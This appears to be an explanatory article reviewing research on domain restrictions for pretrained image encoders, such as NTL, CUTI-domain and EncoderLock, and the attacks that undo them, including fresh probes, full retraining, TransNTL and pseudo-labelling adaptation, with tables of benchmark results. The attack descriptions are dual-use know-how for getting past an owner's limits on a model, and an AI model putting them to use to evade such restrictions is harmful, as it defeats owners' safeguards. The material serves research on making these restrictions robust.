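# Domain restrictions on pretrained encoders, and attackers who train new classifiers to get past them

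## What is restricted, and what can the attacker do?

A domain restriction on a pretrained encoder is a change the owner makes to a machine-learning model so that it stays useful for permitted data and becomes useless for prohibited data. The encoder is the part of the model that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a vector of numbers called features. A much smaller program, called a classifier, can use these features to sort inputs into classes. One encoder can support many classifiers, including some that its owner would never agree to. Owners have mostly relied on terms of use to prevent this, but since about 2022, researchers in machine learning and computer security have tried to build the limit into the model itself. An attacker's most direct way around the restriction is to train a new classifier on the features the altered encoder still produces.

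### Encoders, features and probes

An encoder is useful for many tasks because it is trained on a large collection of data before anyone has a particular task in mind. *REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) describes two common ways to do this with images. In supervised pretraining, developers train a network to classify labelled images, then remove its output layer and keep the rest as the encoder. In self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels, they make altered copies of each image by cropping, flipping or recolouring it. They then train the network to produce similar features for copies of the same image and dissimilar features for copies of different images.

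Companies such as OpenAI and Clarifai sell access to encoders as an online service. Suppose a customer wants software that tells tanks, self-propelled guns and armoured personnel carriers apart in photographs, but has only a few hundred labelled pictures, probably too few to train a large network well. The customer sends each picture to the service, receives its feature vector (or embedding), and trains a small classifier on the vectors and their labels. To identify the vehicle in a new photograph, the customer gets the photograph's vector from the service and runs the classifier on it.

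*Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (2024) has a compact notation for this. Let f be the encoder, h the small classifier with adjustable parameters θ, and D the customer's set of labelled examples (x, y). The customer then solves

$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D} \ell\big(h_\theta(f(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

where ℓ measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The minimisation runs over θ alone. Nothing the customer does here changes f.

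A classifier trained in this way is called a probe, or head. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) used the word "probe" for linear classifiers attached to each layer of a network to measure how easily the classes could be separated at that layer. In that paper, training a probe could never influence the network. Security researchers also leave the network unchanged when they train a probe, but their probes may have several layers. A fresh probe starts from random parameters after the owner has altered the encoder.

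Alain and Bengio illustrate what an encoder provides by printing a photograph of a lion beside its raw bytes. The bytes hold at least as much information, but only the photograph would help a person who had to get away from the lion. They make the formal point that processing never adds information, so the features of a tank picture cannot contain more about the tank than the picture did. The encoder puts the information into a form that a small classifier can use after seeing few examples, and the owner tries to prevent it from doing this for prohibited data.

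### Source, prohibited and admissible domains

The source domain is the data on which the encoder must keep working. The prohibited domain is the data on which the owner wants every probe to fail. Papers in this field usually call the prohibited domain the "target domain", a term borrowed from transfer learning, where it means the data on which one hopes to do well. All other data is admissible, meaning that users may apply the encoder to it but the owner makes no promise about how well it will work.

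The vehicle example comes from the experiments in *Probe-Me-Not* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a method named EncoderLock and was presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025. The source domain is ImageNette, a small set of everyday photographs, and the prohibited domain is a set of military vehicles. The admissible domains are ordinary vehicles such as sedans and buses, which share the "vehicle" half of the prohibited idea; video game weapons such as rifles, which share the "military" half; and animals such as butterflies, which share neither. Comparing the three gives some indication of how far the damage spreads. Many of the paper's other tests use handwritten digits, with one collection (MNIST) as the source and another (USPS, from American post) as the prohibited domain. The digits stand in for something an owner would actually want to block.

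Non-transferable learning (NTL) is the wider practice of training a model to do well on a source domain and badly on a prohibited one. In the standard case the two domains have the same labels, as digit datasets do with 0 to 9, and the survey *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) defines the basic problem this way. An attacker with a probe can use any set of labels, because the probe has its own outputs. Ding and colleagues therefore also test pairs of domains whose labels differ.

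The word "domain" can mean a concept or a dataset. The owner objects to a concept, military vehicles, which has no sharp boundary, but trains the restriction against a particular dataset. The attacker's pictures will generally come from somewhere else, so a restriction that works on the owner's pictures of tanks may not work on the attacker's.

### Features, frozen copies and full weights

How much an attacker can do depends on how they access the encoder. An attacker who gets only features is a customer of an online service, sending inputs and receiving vectors. Qu and colleagues stress that this customer cannot inspect or retrain the encoder. The customer must also query the service for every new input.

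An attacker with a frozen local copy runs the encoder on their own machine and trains probes on its features without changing the encoder. The owner can no longer count or refuse queries. If the copy is sealed so that it outputs only the final features, the attacker can otherwise do much the same as a customer of the service. If it is open, the attacker can also read features from earlier layers, which may still be useful even if the owner has spoiled the final ones.

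An attacker who has the full weights can retrain the encoder along with the classifier. Hong and colleagues assume this "white-box" access, and their benchmark includes attacks that replace and retrain only the last layer of the network and attacks that retrain all of it. Replacing the last layer is close to training a fresh probe, while retraining the whole network is a different and usually stronger attack. An open encoder that the attacker has downloaded stays frozen only if the attacker chooses not to retrain it or lacks the budget to.

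DINOv3, an image encoder from Meta, is an example of full-weights access. Meta released the pretrained models in several variants with the training code, according to The Decoder's *Meta makes its state of the art DINOv3 image analysis model available*. Meta's *DINOv3 License* bars users from end uses that trade controls prohibit, including "military or warfare purposes". This contractual restriction gives Meta grounds for complaint against somebody who builds the tank classifier, but it doesn't change the features that person would compute.

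*StolenEncoder* (2022) describes an attack in which a paying customer of an encoder service uses a modest number of queries to train an imitation of the encoder, aiming for one that supports classifiers as accurate as the original does. An imitation of a restricted encoder would presumably inherit much of the restriction, but the attacker would have its weights instead of only query access. Ding and colleagues leave model stealing out of scope.

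### EncoderLock's threat model

A threat model is a description of what each side wants, knows and can do. EncoderLock's threat model covers image encoders and classification tasks. EncoderLock alters a small share of the encoder's weights. In its main version, it does this while training against a series of newly initialized probes, one after another.

In Ding and colleagues' setting, the attacker wants to classify prohibited images accurately. The attacker sends images to the encoder and gets features back, through a service or from a sealed local copy, but doesn't know the encoder's structure or parameters. The attacker can train any classifier on those features, with any optimiser and learning rate, and starts with a small amount of labelled data from the prohibited domain. Ding and colleagues suggest about 10% of the training data and use that share in their main experiments; in a separate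 test they let the attacker have up to all of it. The share matters because an attacker with plenty of labelled images has less need for a pretrained encoder.

The owner controls the encoder completely until release and has no view of anything afterwards. The owner cannot inspect the attacker's data to check whether it is prohibited, and does not know what classifier the attacker will train or how. (A real service does receive the images its customers send, and could try to screen them. The threat model sets that defence aside, which makes the owner's task harder but lets the results apply to sealed local copies too.)

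Ding and colleagues also vary what the owner knows about the prohibited domain. In the easiest case the owner has a labelled dataset, and in a harder one the images have no labels. In the hardest, the owner has only a "theme", such as the phrase "military vehicles", and must generate synthetic pictures from text descriptions. The attacker needs labelled data to train a probe, and so can easily know more about the prohibited domain than the owner did when building the defence.

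The attacker also has the advantage of moving second, because the owner has to fix the encoder before the attacker picks a probe. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and chooses the data, classifier and training method accordingly. The owner therefore needs a claim that covers every probe someone might train, but any experiment can test only some of them.

### Withholding help and keeping a secret

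The customer with the tank photographs can already look at them but lacks a classifier to sort them. In capability restriction, the encoder's owner wants to keep the customer from using the encoder to build one.

Attribute hiding involves a different situation. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) describes systems that split a model in two to protect privacy. The user's device computes features from a photograph and sends them to a remote server, which completes the task without receiving the photograph. An attacker who observes the features tries to infer something about the person that the task did not require, such as race when the task was to predict gender. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) studies the same problem with tweets. The attacker tries to recover the tweet author's race, gender or age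 from feature vectors, without access to the encoder or the original text.

The two kinds of attack are easy to confuse because in both, the attacker trains a classifier on pairs of feature vectors and labels, and a defender can train the encoder to make a rival classifier fail. Song and Shmatikov present one of each. In the privacy attack, the attacker has an observed feature vector, a separate labelled collection of inputs, and a way to run the encoder on that collection. In the other, which they call re-purposing, the attacker attaches a new classifier to some layer of an existing model and trains the combination on a dataset too small to be enough on its own.

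But the same score can mean that protection failed in the first problem and succeeded in the second. Elazar and Goldberg say that an attribute has leaked if a classifier can predict it from the features with better than chance accuracy, and that it is guarded if no such classifier can be trained. This standard makes sense for private attributes, since even a slight edge over guessing tells the attacker something about people who never agreed to disclose it. It is far too strict for a tank classifier, which is useless if it beats guessing by only three points.

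An attacker who has only the features must work from those, but the customer who has the photographs can discard the encoder and train on the pixels.

Hiding an attribute and restricting a domain also require different things of an encoder. To hide an author's race while still conveying a tweet's sentiment, the encoder must separate two facts about the same input. A domain restriction instead separates different inputs, such as pictures of tanks and pictures of spaniels. In principle, an encoder could give every tank the same vector and leave the vectors for spaniels unchanged, and then no probe could distinguish one tank from another. So a failure to hide an attribute does not show that a domain restriction must fail, though it can still show how much information a particular kind of training tends to leave in the encoding.

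### What counts as a low score

The lowest of the usual baselines is chance, the accuracy expected from picking a class uniformly at random. It is 10% with ten classes and 1% with a hundred.

Majority-class accuracy is the score of a classifier that always gives the most common label. It equals chance when every class has the same number of test examples, as Elazar and Goldberg arranged in their data, and is higher otherwise. One of Song and Shmatikov's tasks is to decide whether two cropped heads come from the same photograph. Random guessing would be right half the time, but always giving the more common answer is right 68.5% of the time on their data. A probe with 65% accuracy on that task would score well above chance without showing any skill. A score far below chance doesn't show that the defender is safe either, because swapping the answers of a two-way classifier that is wrong nine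 times in ten makes it right nine times in ten.

The train-from-scratch baseline is the accuracy that the attacker reaches with the same data and no pretrained encoder. Ding and colleagues call a restricted encoder secure if probes on the prohibited domain do no better than a chosen threshold and accuracy on the source domain falls by less than a set amount, 2% in their example. They propose the train-from-scratch accuracy as the threshold, which would leave an attacker with no reason to use the encoder.

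A restricted encoder can fail the standard of attribute hiding and still meet the standard of capability restriction. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that there are ten types of military vehicle and that tanks make up 30% of the test pictures. Chance is then 10%, and majority-class accuracy is 30%. A network trained from scratch on the attacker's pictures reaches 45%, and a probe on the restricted encoder reaches 38%. The probe beats both chance and majority-class accuracy, so the features still carry some information about vehicle types, and attribute hiding has failed. Capability restriction has succeeded, because the attacker would do better without the encoder.

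I think training from scratch is the right baseline for capability restriction, but it is harder to define than the other two baselines.

The security threshold is the performance of a network trained from scratch, which depends on the network's design, how much data it gets, and how carefully someone tunes it. If researchers give this network more data than the attacker would have, the threshold rises, and an encoder that still helps the attacker can pass. The baseline also leaves out other encoders the attacker could use. A customer blocked by one service can download an unrestricted model and train a tank classifier on that instead, even if the service's encoder fully meets the definition of security.

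## Does a newly trained classifier undo an ordinary domain restriction?

A newly trained classifier does undo an ordinary domain restriction in many cases, though the largest set of tests seems at first to show the opposite. The early methods protect a complete model, meaning an encoder and the classifier its owner trained for it. *Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that trains a recommendation system on data from adults and wants to stop anyone from using it on teenagers. Anyone who uses the owner's classifier on the prohibited data gets poor answers, but an attacker can train a new classifier on the encoder's outputs instead.

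### The NTL loss

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. Wang and colleagues start from a simple one:

$$L = L_S - \min(\beta,\ \alpha L_P)$$

Here L_S is the model's error on source images, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities it predicts and the true label. L_P is the same error on prohibited images. Because of the minus sign, the model lowers its loss by getting source images right and prohibited images wrong. L_P can grow without limit as the model becomes more confident in wrong answers, and would soon outweigh L_S, so α (0.1 in the experiments) scales it down and β (1.0) caps the scaled value. Once αL_P reaches β, doing even worse on prohibited images no longer lowers the loss.

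Wang and colleagues saw a weakness in this loss. Training might change only the classifier and leave the encoder's features much as they were. An attacker could then restore the accuracy by refitting the classifier on a few labelled prohibited images. To prevent this, they added a term for the distance between the two domains in feature space:

$$L_{ntl} = L_S - \min(\beta,\ \alpha L_P L_{dis}), \qquad L_{dis} = \min(\beta',\ \alpha' \cdot \mathrm{MMD})$$

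MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how different two collections of vectors are. Write s and s′ for the features of two source images, and p and p′ for the features of two prohibited ones. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(s,s')] + \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(s,p)], \qquad k(a,b) = e^{-\|a-b\|^2}$$

The function k equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The averages over (s, s′) and (p, p′) measure how tightly each domain's features cluster, and the average over (s, p) measures how close the domains are to each other. Moving the domains apart therefore raises the MMD. Since the loss multiplies L_dis by L_P, wrong answers reduce the loss more when the domains are far apart.

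NTL's justification comes from information theory. Researchers who want a model to work across domains usually try to remove information about the domain from its features, whereas NTL tries to increase it. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, pushing the MMD to its limit increases this information. But the same features can also carry information about the class, so they can identify a digit both as coming from USPS and as a 7.

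Wang and colleagues also argue that a larger error on prohibited images means the features carry less information about the labels. But a larger error gives little protection against a new probe. A classifier that labels every 3 as an 8 and every 8 as a 3 gets every one of those digits wrong, yet its features separate them perfectly.

NTL works well while the owner's classifier is still attached. Wang and colleagues tested it on pairs of five digit datasets, and accuracy on the prohibited dataset usually fell to around the chance level of 10%. Average accuracy on the source fell by 1% to 2.3% of its original value.

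### Why distant classes can stay separate

Suppose an encoder puts USPS digits into neat clusters, one for each digit, and training then adds the same large vector c to every USPS feature. Distances among the USPS features do not change, so the average over (p, p′) stays the same. Their distances from the source features grow, so the average over (s, p) falls towards zero and the MMD rises, which the loss rewards.

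This shift does not hinder the attacker. A linear probe scores each class by computing w·z + b, where z is the feature vector and the attacker learns the weights w and the constant b. The shift changes z to z + c. A new probe can keep the same w, replace b with b − w·c, and produce the same scores as before.

The MMD is somewhat sensitive to class structure. If the encoder squeezed all the prohibited features into a single point, the average over (p, p′) would reach its maximum of 1, and no probe could tell the digits apart. But the loss pushes well-separated clusters together only very weakly. For two clusters 3 units apart, k is about 0.0001, and moving them slightly closer barely changes the loss. The model can also reach the cap β through confident errors by the attached classifier, after which the loss no longer moves the features.

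### CUTI-domain

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Barrier*, also noted that NTL's distance term ignores classes, but they were concerned that this harms recognition on the source domain. Their alternative, CUTI-domain (Compact Un-Transferable Isolation), distinguishes an image's content from its style, which includes texture, brightness and background. They treat the mean and variance of an image's features as its style. During training, a small module rescales and shifts the features of prohibited images, using values it computes from the mean and variance of source features. The resulting features keep the prohibited image's content but have a style closer to the source. They make up the isolation domain, which lies between the source and prohibited domains.

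Training alternates between two kinds of epoch, or pass through the data. In both, the model learns to classify source images correctly. It also learns to misclassify the mixtures in one kind and the actual prohibited images in the other. The loss is the error on the source images minus the error on the mixtures or prohibited images, with no term for distance between features.

So CUTI-domain's loss again depends on the model's final answers, an approach the NTL paper had warned about. The mixtures influence the encoder, since training passes through all its layers, but the loss doesn't measure whether another classifier could still sort the prohibited images. *Say No to Freeloader* (2024) extends the method as CUPI-domain, adding memory banks that store features for each class and domain.

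### New probes on NTL and CUTI-domain

Ding and colleagues tested both methods by training new probes on each restricted encoder, using 10% of the prohibited training data. The encoders came from a convolutional network called VGG-11. The tests used two greyscale datasets, MNIST and USPS, and three colour ones. MNIST-M places MNIST digits on varied backgrounds, SVHN contains house numbers from Google Street View, and SYN-D contains synthetic digits on noisy backgrounds. The table gives accuracy in percent, with "before" meaning the unrestricted encoder.

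| Source → prohibited | Prohibited: before | NTL | CUTI | Source: before | NTL | CUTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-M → USPS | 94.7 | 77.3 | 90.6 | 94.2 | 81.6 | 66.6 |
| USPS → MNIST-M | 65.2 | 12.8 | 33.7 | 97.9 | 90.2 | 93.9 |
| MNIST → USPS | 96.4 | 78.1 | 93.6 | 99.5 | 97.4 | 97.9 |
| SVHN → USPS | 92.7 | 88.4 | 91.3 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 62.1 |
| SYN-D → MNIST | 97.1 | 90.6 | 96.0 | 99.8 | 95.9 | 87.1 |
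| USPS → SYN-D | 87.1 | 28.2 | 77.7 | 97.9 | 89.2 | 92.8 |
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 68.2 | 33.7 | 56.1 | 99.5 | 97.6 | 98.1 |
| SVHN → MNIST-M | 71.5 | 72.6 | 61.5 | 94.0 | 77.8 | 65.4 |
| SYN-D → MNIST-M | 71.5 | 56.1 | 66.1 | 99.8 | 89.8 | 90.7 |

Averaged over the nine pairs, a new probe on the prohibited domain scores 82.7% before restriction, 59.8% after NTL and 74.1% after CUTI-domain. With MNIST-M as the source and USPS prohibited, the new probe scores 77.3% on the NTL encoder, compared with 13.7% for the owner's classifier in the original NTL experiments. These two figures come from separately trained models, but the gap is much too large for that alone to explain.

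Ding and colleagues plotted the features for this pair. NTL had moved the two domains apart, but USPS digits of the same class still formed clusters. The clusters were even clearer under CUTI-domain. A probe trained on its encoder scored 90.6% on USPS and only 66.6% on MNIST-M, the domain the encoder was supposed to work on.

NTL does resist a new probe in some pairs. With USPS as the source and MNIST-M prohibited, the probe gets only 12.8%, close to chance. NTL's three lowest scores all come from pairs with a greyscale source and a prohibited domain in colour. With USPS and MNIST-M, the restricted encoder also fell from 58.2% to 19.3% on SVHN and from 87.1% to 33.8% on SYN-D, the other colour collections, though neither was prohibited. It still reached 93.4% on MNIST, which is greyscale. NTL seems to have damaged the encoder's handling of colour digits in general, which stopped the probe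 but restricted far more than the owner asked for.

Ding and colleagues' results call for some caution because they were testing competitors to their own method and may not have tuned them as carefully as their inventors did. When Wang and colleagues used MNIST-M as the source, their NTL models kept about 89% accuracy on it, compared with 81.6% in Ding and colleagues' tests. Better tuning might recover that lost source accuracy, but it is less clear why it would break up the clusters in the prohibited domain.

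### NTLBench

Hong and colleagues built NTLBench to compare restriction methods under the same conditions. The software includes nine groups of datasets, five families of networks, five restriction methods and fifteen attacks, which allows at least 40,000 experiments. The published results cover a small part of this. They use a network called VGG-13, and all the attacks use two datasets, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Each contains small photographs in ten classes, such as ships and cats. For each method, the researchers tried five settings around the original values and kept the one that did best on held-out data. The attacker gets 10% of the training set and trains for up to 50 epochs.

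Besides NTL, CUTI-domain and CUPI-domain, the benchmark includes H-NTL and SOPHON. H-NTL trains the model to classify prohibited images by style and ignore their content. SOPHON simulates an attacker's retraining while it builds the restriction.

Before any attack, all five methods lower accuracy on prohibited data, but on harder datasets they can also ruin accuracy on the source. On DomainNet, which has many more classes, an ordinary model gets 45.6% on the source, while NTL gets 7.6% and CUPI-domain gets 0.8%. The restrictions look much better on CIFAR and STL, where an ordinary model trained only on the source gets 88.2% on the source and 65.7% on the prohibited domain. Four of the methods cut accuracy on the prohibited domain to between 9.9% and 11.3% and keep at least 83.9% on the source. The fifth, SOPHON, gets 24.8% on the prohibited domain and 69.5% on the source.

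Five of the fifteen attacks use source images, and four use labelled prohibited images. The other six use unlabelled prohibited images. They apply source-free domain adaptation, which developers normally use to adapt a trained model to a new kind of data when they no longer have the original training set. The table shows the percent accuracy on the prohibited domain after each attack.

| Attack | Attacker's data | NTL | CUTI | H-NTL | SOPHON | CUPI |
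|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 9.9 | 10.7 | 9.9 | 24.8 | 11.3 |
| Train a new last layer only | labelled prohibited | 9.6 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 16.8 | 12.1 |
| Retrain the old last layer only | labelled prohibited | 10.2 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 24.5 | 11.0 |
| Retrain everything, new last layer | labelled prohibited | 37.8 | 15.9 | 10.4 | 68.5 | 53.1 |
| Retrain everything, old last layer | labelled prohibited | 17.6 | 8.8 | 53.3 | 72.9 | 58.4 |
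| Best of four ordinary retrainings | labelled source | 10.0 | 10.9 | 16.2 | 38.1 | 11.4 |
| TransNTL | labelled source | 44.3 | 61.0 | 63.7 | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| SHOT | unlabelled prohibited | 29.6 | 34.7 | 41.9 | 56.7 | 11.3 |
| CoWA | unlabelled prohibited | 12.4 | 12.7 | 10.1 | 26.1 | 11.3 |
| NRC | unlabelled prohibited | 19.8 | 35.5 | 12.1 | 55.6 | 12.2 |
| PLUE | unlabelled prohibited | 52.8 | 63.8 | 20.1 | 41.1 | 43.6 |
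| AdaContrast | unlabelled prohibited | 9.8 | 10.0 | 12.1 | 33.4 | 11.3 |
| DIFO | unlabelled prohibited | 9.2 | 9.2 | 42.1 | 51.3 | 10.4 |

Each method fails against at least one attack. But the attack closest to training a fresh probe, which trains a new last layer on labelled prohibited images, barely works. It leaves four of the methods between 9.6% and 12.1%, and SOPHON at 16.8%.

### Why do the probing results disagree?

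Ding and colleagues' probes often succeeded against NTL and CUTI-domain, but the equivalent attack in NTLBench left both at chance accuracy. The experiments differ in several ways, so any explanation for the different results is conjecture.

Differences between the images may explain some of the gap. Digits are simple shapes, and a probe may be able to separate them using features that have lost most of their detail. Photographs of cats and dogs vary much more within each class, so the same loss of detail could prevent a probe from telling them apart. This can't explain all of the gap, though, because NTL also resisted a probe on some pairs of digit collections.

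The experiments also split the network into encoder and classifier at different points. A standard VGG network has a stack of convolutional layers followed by three dense layers. Ding and colleagues treat the convolutional layers as the encoder and train new dense layers on top, whereas the NTLBench attack replaces only the last layer. If a restriction does most of its damage in the first two dense layers, Ding and colleagues' attack removes that damage, while the NTLBench attack leaves it in place. Training probes at several depths of the same network would test this.

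There is also good reason to suspect that some of the attackers' classifiers were trained badly. Before any attack, SOPHON's original last layer scores 24.8% on prohibited images. A new last layer that the attacker trained with labels on the same frozen features scored only 16.8%.

The attacks that retrain the whole network give similar signs. CUTI-domain's network classified photographs from the source domain well before the attack. After the attacker retrained all of it on labelled photographs from the prohibited domain, keeping the old last layer, its accuracy was at chance on both domains (8.8% on the prohibited domain and 10.1% on the source).

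A finding in *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile* (Hong, Shen and Liu, 2024) points to one possible cause. NTL and CUTI-domain models put all the prohibited images into a single class, and their largest output score is far higher than an ordinary model's. If the values inside the network are also extremely large, an ordinary learning rate could produce steps too big for training to settle. An attacker could rescale the features and try several learning rates before concluding that the encoder's features are useless.

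### Recovering the prohibited domain without its labels

The results for CUTI-domain show that failed attacks can make a restriction look stronger than it is. All four attacks that used labelled prohibited images left CUTI-domain at 15.9% or below, but TransNTL raised it to 61.0% without any prohibited images, and PLUE raised it to 63.8% with unlabelled ones. An unrestricted model gets 65.7%.

In theory, an attacker who has labelled prohibited images and can retrain every weight has the advantage over both. That attack scored low, but the network was still able to relearn the task, because other ways of adjusting the same weights restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. To sort the prohibited images, the network must have relied largely on what it had already learned about the source classes.

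TransNTL, which Hong and colleagues introduced in the same 2024 paper, exploits the restriction's tendency to spread to any image that doesn't look like a clean source image. They tested models with MNIST as the source domain and MNIST-M as the prohibited domain, adding a moderate amount of random noise to the MNIST images. An ordinary model still classified 95.6% of the noisy digits correctly, but the NTL model's accuracy fell to 66.1% and the CUTI-domain model's to 9.1%. Both restricted models tended to give the noisy source images the same label they gave prohibited ones.

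An attacker can therefore use altered source images as a substitute for prohibited data. TransNTL applies several kinds of distortion to a small set of source images, then retrains the model to give each distorted image the same answer as the clean original. It also favours weights that can change slightly without much harm to performance on these images, which helps the repair extend to new data. As the model learns to handle distortions, its accuracy on the prohibited domain also recovers, by up to about 72 percentage points in Hong and colleagues' experiments with 10% of the source data. As a defence, Hong and colleagues propose including this kind of repair while building the restriction, so that the model already behaves normally on distorted source images.

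Like many methods of source-free domain adaptation, PLUE uses the model's own predictions as provisional labels for the new images, giving less weight to those that seem uncertain. Wang and colleagues predicted in 2021 that such methods would be ineffective against NTL. In NTLBench, AdaContrast and DIFO are ineffective and CoWA is nearly so, but PLUE raises the NTL model's accuracy from 9.9% to 52.8%. An owner who had tested only against DIFO would have seen 9.2% accuracy and might have concluded that the restriction was secure.

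TransNTL and PLUE change the encoder's weights, so their success does not prove that a probe on the frozen features would have worked. *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (2025) comes closer to showing that the ability survives in the restricted model, because its attack leaves the weights unchanged and recovers much of the lost accuracy by making prohibited images resemble permitted ones.

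## How does self-challenging training work?

In self-challenging training, the owner attacks the encoder while building the restriction. After changing the encoder, the owner trains a new probe on prohibited images to see how useful the features still are, then changes the encoder again to make that probe fail. Ding and colleagues introduced the procedure in EncoderLock because a restriction trained against one fixed classifier might stop only that classifier. They use it only in supervised EncoderLock, the version for owners who have labelled prohibited images.

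### One round of supervised EncoderLock

The owner starts with the pretrained encoder, a classifier for the source domain, and labelled images from both domains. Some of the prohibited images stay aside for validation. Each round then has four steps:

1. The owner ranks the encoder's weights by how much they matter to the prohibited domain compared with the source domain. The top N go on a list of weights that may change.
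2. The owner adjusts every weight on the list to lower a loss that favours good answers on source images and bad answers on prohibited ones. The rest of the encoder stays as it was.
3. The owner freezes the encoder, gives a new probe random parameters, and trains it on prohibited images with their correct labels.
4. The owner measures this probe's accuracy on the validation images. Training ends if the accuracy is below a chosen goal. Otherwise another round begins, and the owner now has to make the new probe fail.

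Each round adds at most N weights to the set of changed weights. By default, N is 100 and there are at most 100 rounds (R), so at most 10,000 weights can change. ResNet-18, one of the networks in the experiments, has 11.4 million parameters, so more than 99.9% of them keep their original values. The printed algorithm also stops if the number of changed weights exceeds N × R, but R rounds can't change that many, so training ends only when a probe falls below the goal or the rounds run out.

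The next round uses the probe from step 3 to compute the error on prohibited images. The conference slides by Ding and colleagues show one prohibited-domain probe replacing another while the source classifier stays in place. The first round also needs a probe, but the printed algorithm creates one only after the first change to the encoder, so the owner presumably trains the first probe on the unaltered encoder.

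The owner decides when to stop training based on a single probe. If that probe trains badly, the owner may stop while the features are still useful. The owner could guard against this by training several probes from different random starts before accepting the result, which would add little computation if done only at the end.

### Choosing the weights

EncoderLock ranks weights by their gradients. The gradient of a loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Let L_S be the classification error on source images and L_P the error on prohibited images (Ding and colleagues write L_T, for "target"). The score of weight i in layer l is

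$$\text{score}_{l,i} = \left|\frac{\nabla L_P^{\,l,i}}{\nabla L_S^{\,l,i}}\right|$$

A high score means that a small change to the weight would affect the prohibited domain much more than the source domain. (The slides print the ratio the other way up, which would select the weights that matter most to the source. The paper's text makes clear that the prohibited domain goes on top.)

Ding and colleagues give two reasons to expect that such weights exist. First, different domains depend on different weights. When they ran a small network trained on MNIST digits with USPS digits as input, the gradients had a visibly different pattern. Second, large networks have many more weights than they need, which is why developers can often delete a large share of them with little loss of accuracy.

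The ratio tends to be high for weights that the source domain hardly uses, even if the prohibited domain hardly uses them either. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 0.5 on prohibited images and 0.1 on source images, giving it a score of 5. Another has gradients of 0.001 and 0.000001, giving it a score of 1,000. The second ranks far higher, although the same small change to the first would have 500 times as much effect on the prohibited domain. This ranking helps protect performance on the source domain but could make the restriction slow to build.

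The scores can also be noisy. Pretraining tends to stop at a point where the average source gradients are small, and EncoderLock calculates the scores from one batch of images per domain. A weight could therefore rank highly because its source gradient happened to be near zero on that batch. Gradients also estimate only the effect of small changes, so a weight that looks unimportant to the source domain may matter once the owner has changed it a lot. The owner relies on the loss in step 2 to keep the total damage to the source domain low.

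The list grows each round. A weight chosen in round 3 can still change in round 50, so the owner can revise earlier changes when a new probe gets past them. Ding and colleagues tried values of N from 1 to 200 and found that training did not converge within 100 rounds when N was very small. Larger values changed more of the encoder, which could make it less useful for other tasks.

### The EncoderLock loss

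In step 2, the owner lowers

$$L_{el} = L_S + \log\left(1 + a\,\frac{L_S}{L_P}\right)$$

where a is 1,000 by default. L_S and L_P are cross-entropy losses. For a single image, the cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and the loss averages this over the images.

Earlier methods subtracted a penalty that depended only on the prohibited domain. Ding and colleagues argue that this made training unstable when the source and prohibited-domain losses differed greatly in size, as they do when the source loss is near zero. Using the ratio of the two losses ties the penalty to the source loss, and taking the logarithm keeps the penalty from growing too quickly.

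The table shows the EncoderLock loss for three values of L_P when L_S is 0.05 and the prohibited domain has ten classes. The last column shows how quickly the loss falls as L_P rises.

| L_P | Typical probability given to the correct label | L_el | Fall in L_el per unit rise in L_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 74% | 5.17 | 3.3 |
| 2.3 | 10%, or chance | 3.17 | 0.42 |
| 23 | about one in ten billion | 1.20 | 0.03 |

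If the current probe gives every class the same probability, L_P is 2.3 and the EncoderLock loss is about 3.17. The owner then trains a new probe. If this probe learns to classify the images and lowers L_P to 0.3, the EncoderLock loss rises to about 5.17, and the owner updates the encoder to reduce that loss again.

The EncoderLock loss also discourages damage to performance on the source domain. At L_S = 0.05 and L_P = 2.3, a small rise in L_S raises the loss by about 20 times that amount. This may help to explain why source accuracy held up at every value of a that Ding and colleagues tested.

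But training can also lower the EncoderLock loss without making the probe worse on prohibited images. If L_S falls from 0.05 to 0.0001 while L_P stays at 0.3, the loss drops from 5.17 to 0.29. This could happen if the model just became more confident about source images it already classifies correctly. The choice of weights makes this less likely, because the listed weights have little effect on the source domain. The large value of a also helps, because the penalty fades only when L_S is very small. If the loss fell this way anyway, step 4 would show that the probe's accuracy was still high.

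### Confidently wrong answers

A more serious problem is that the owner's training rewards making the present probe confidently wrong, which can happen without removing the information the probe used. If the features carry no information about the classes, a probe that makes the best use of them performs at chance. In the table, the EncoderLock loss keeps falling as L_P rises past that level, from 3.17 at L_P = 2.3 to 1.20 at L_P = 23.

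The encoder might, for example, just swap the features of 3s and 8s, and a fresh probe could learn the new arrangement.

Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, identified this problem in systems for hiding private attributes. They imagine an attribute with three possible values, of which the first is correct. One classifier gives the values probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5, and another gives each about 0.33. A loss based only on the correct value's probability rates the two equally, but the first classifier's output carries more information because it favours one wrong value over the other.

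Roy and Boddeti instead train the encoder to make the classifier as uncertain as possible, ideally assigning equal probability to each value of the private attribute. They prove that when this attribute is independent of the task the encoder must support, the best encoder under their formulation makes the best classifier predict these equal probabilities. Updating the encoder also requires no labels for the private attribute, although training the classifier still does.

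A fixed target of this kind could also make domain restrictions easier to train. Hong and colleagues note that methods that aim for a chosen output usually converge better than methods that keep increasing the error on prohibited images, which can have trouble converging. SOPHON, the method that simulates an attacker's retraining, has a version that aims for equal probabilities.

But equal probabilities from one probe wouldn't show that the classes had become inseparable. If the encoder made every feature vector a thousand times shorter, a linear probe with no constant terms would produce scores close to zero and nearly equal probabilities. A new probe with weights a thousand times larger would recover the original scores. So a better loss would remove the incentive for confident errors, but the owner would still need to train new probes.

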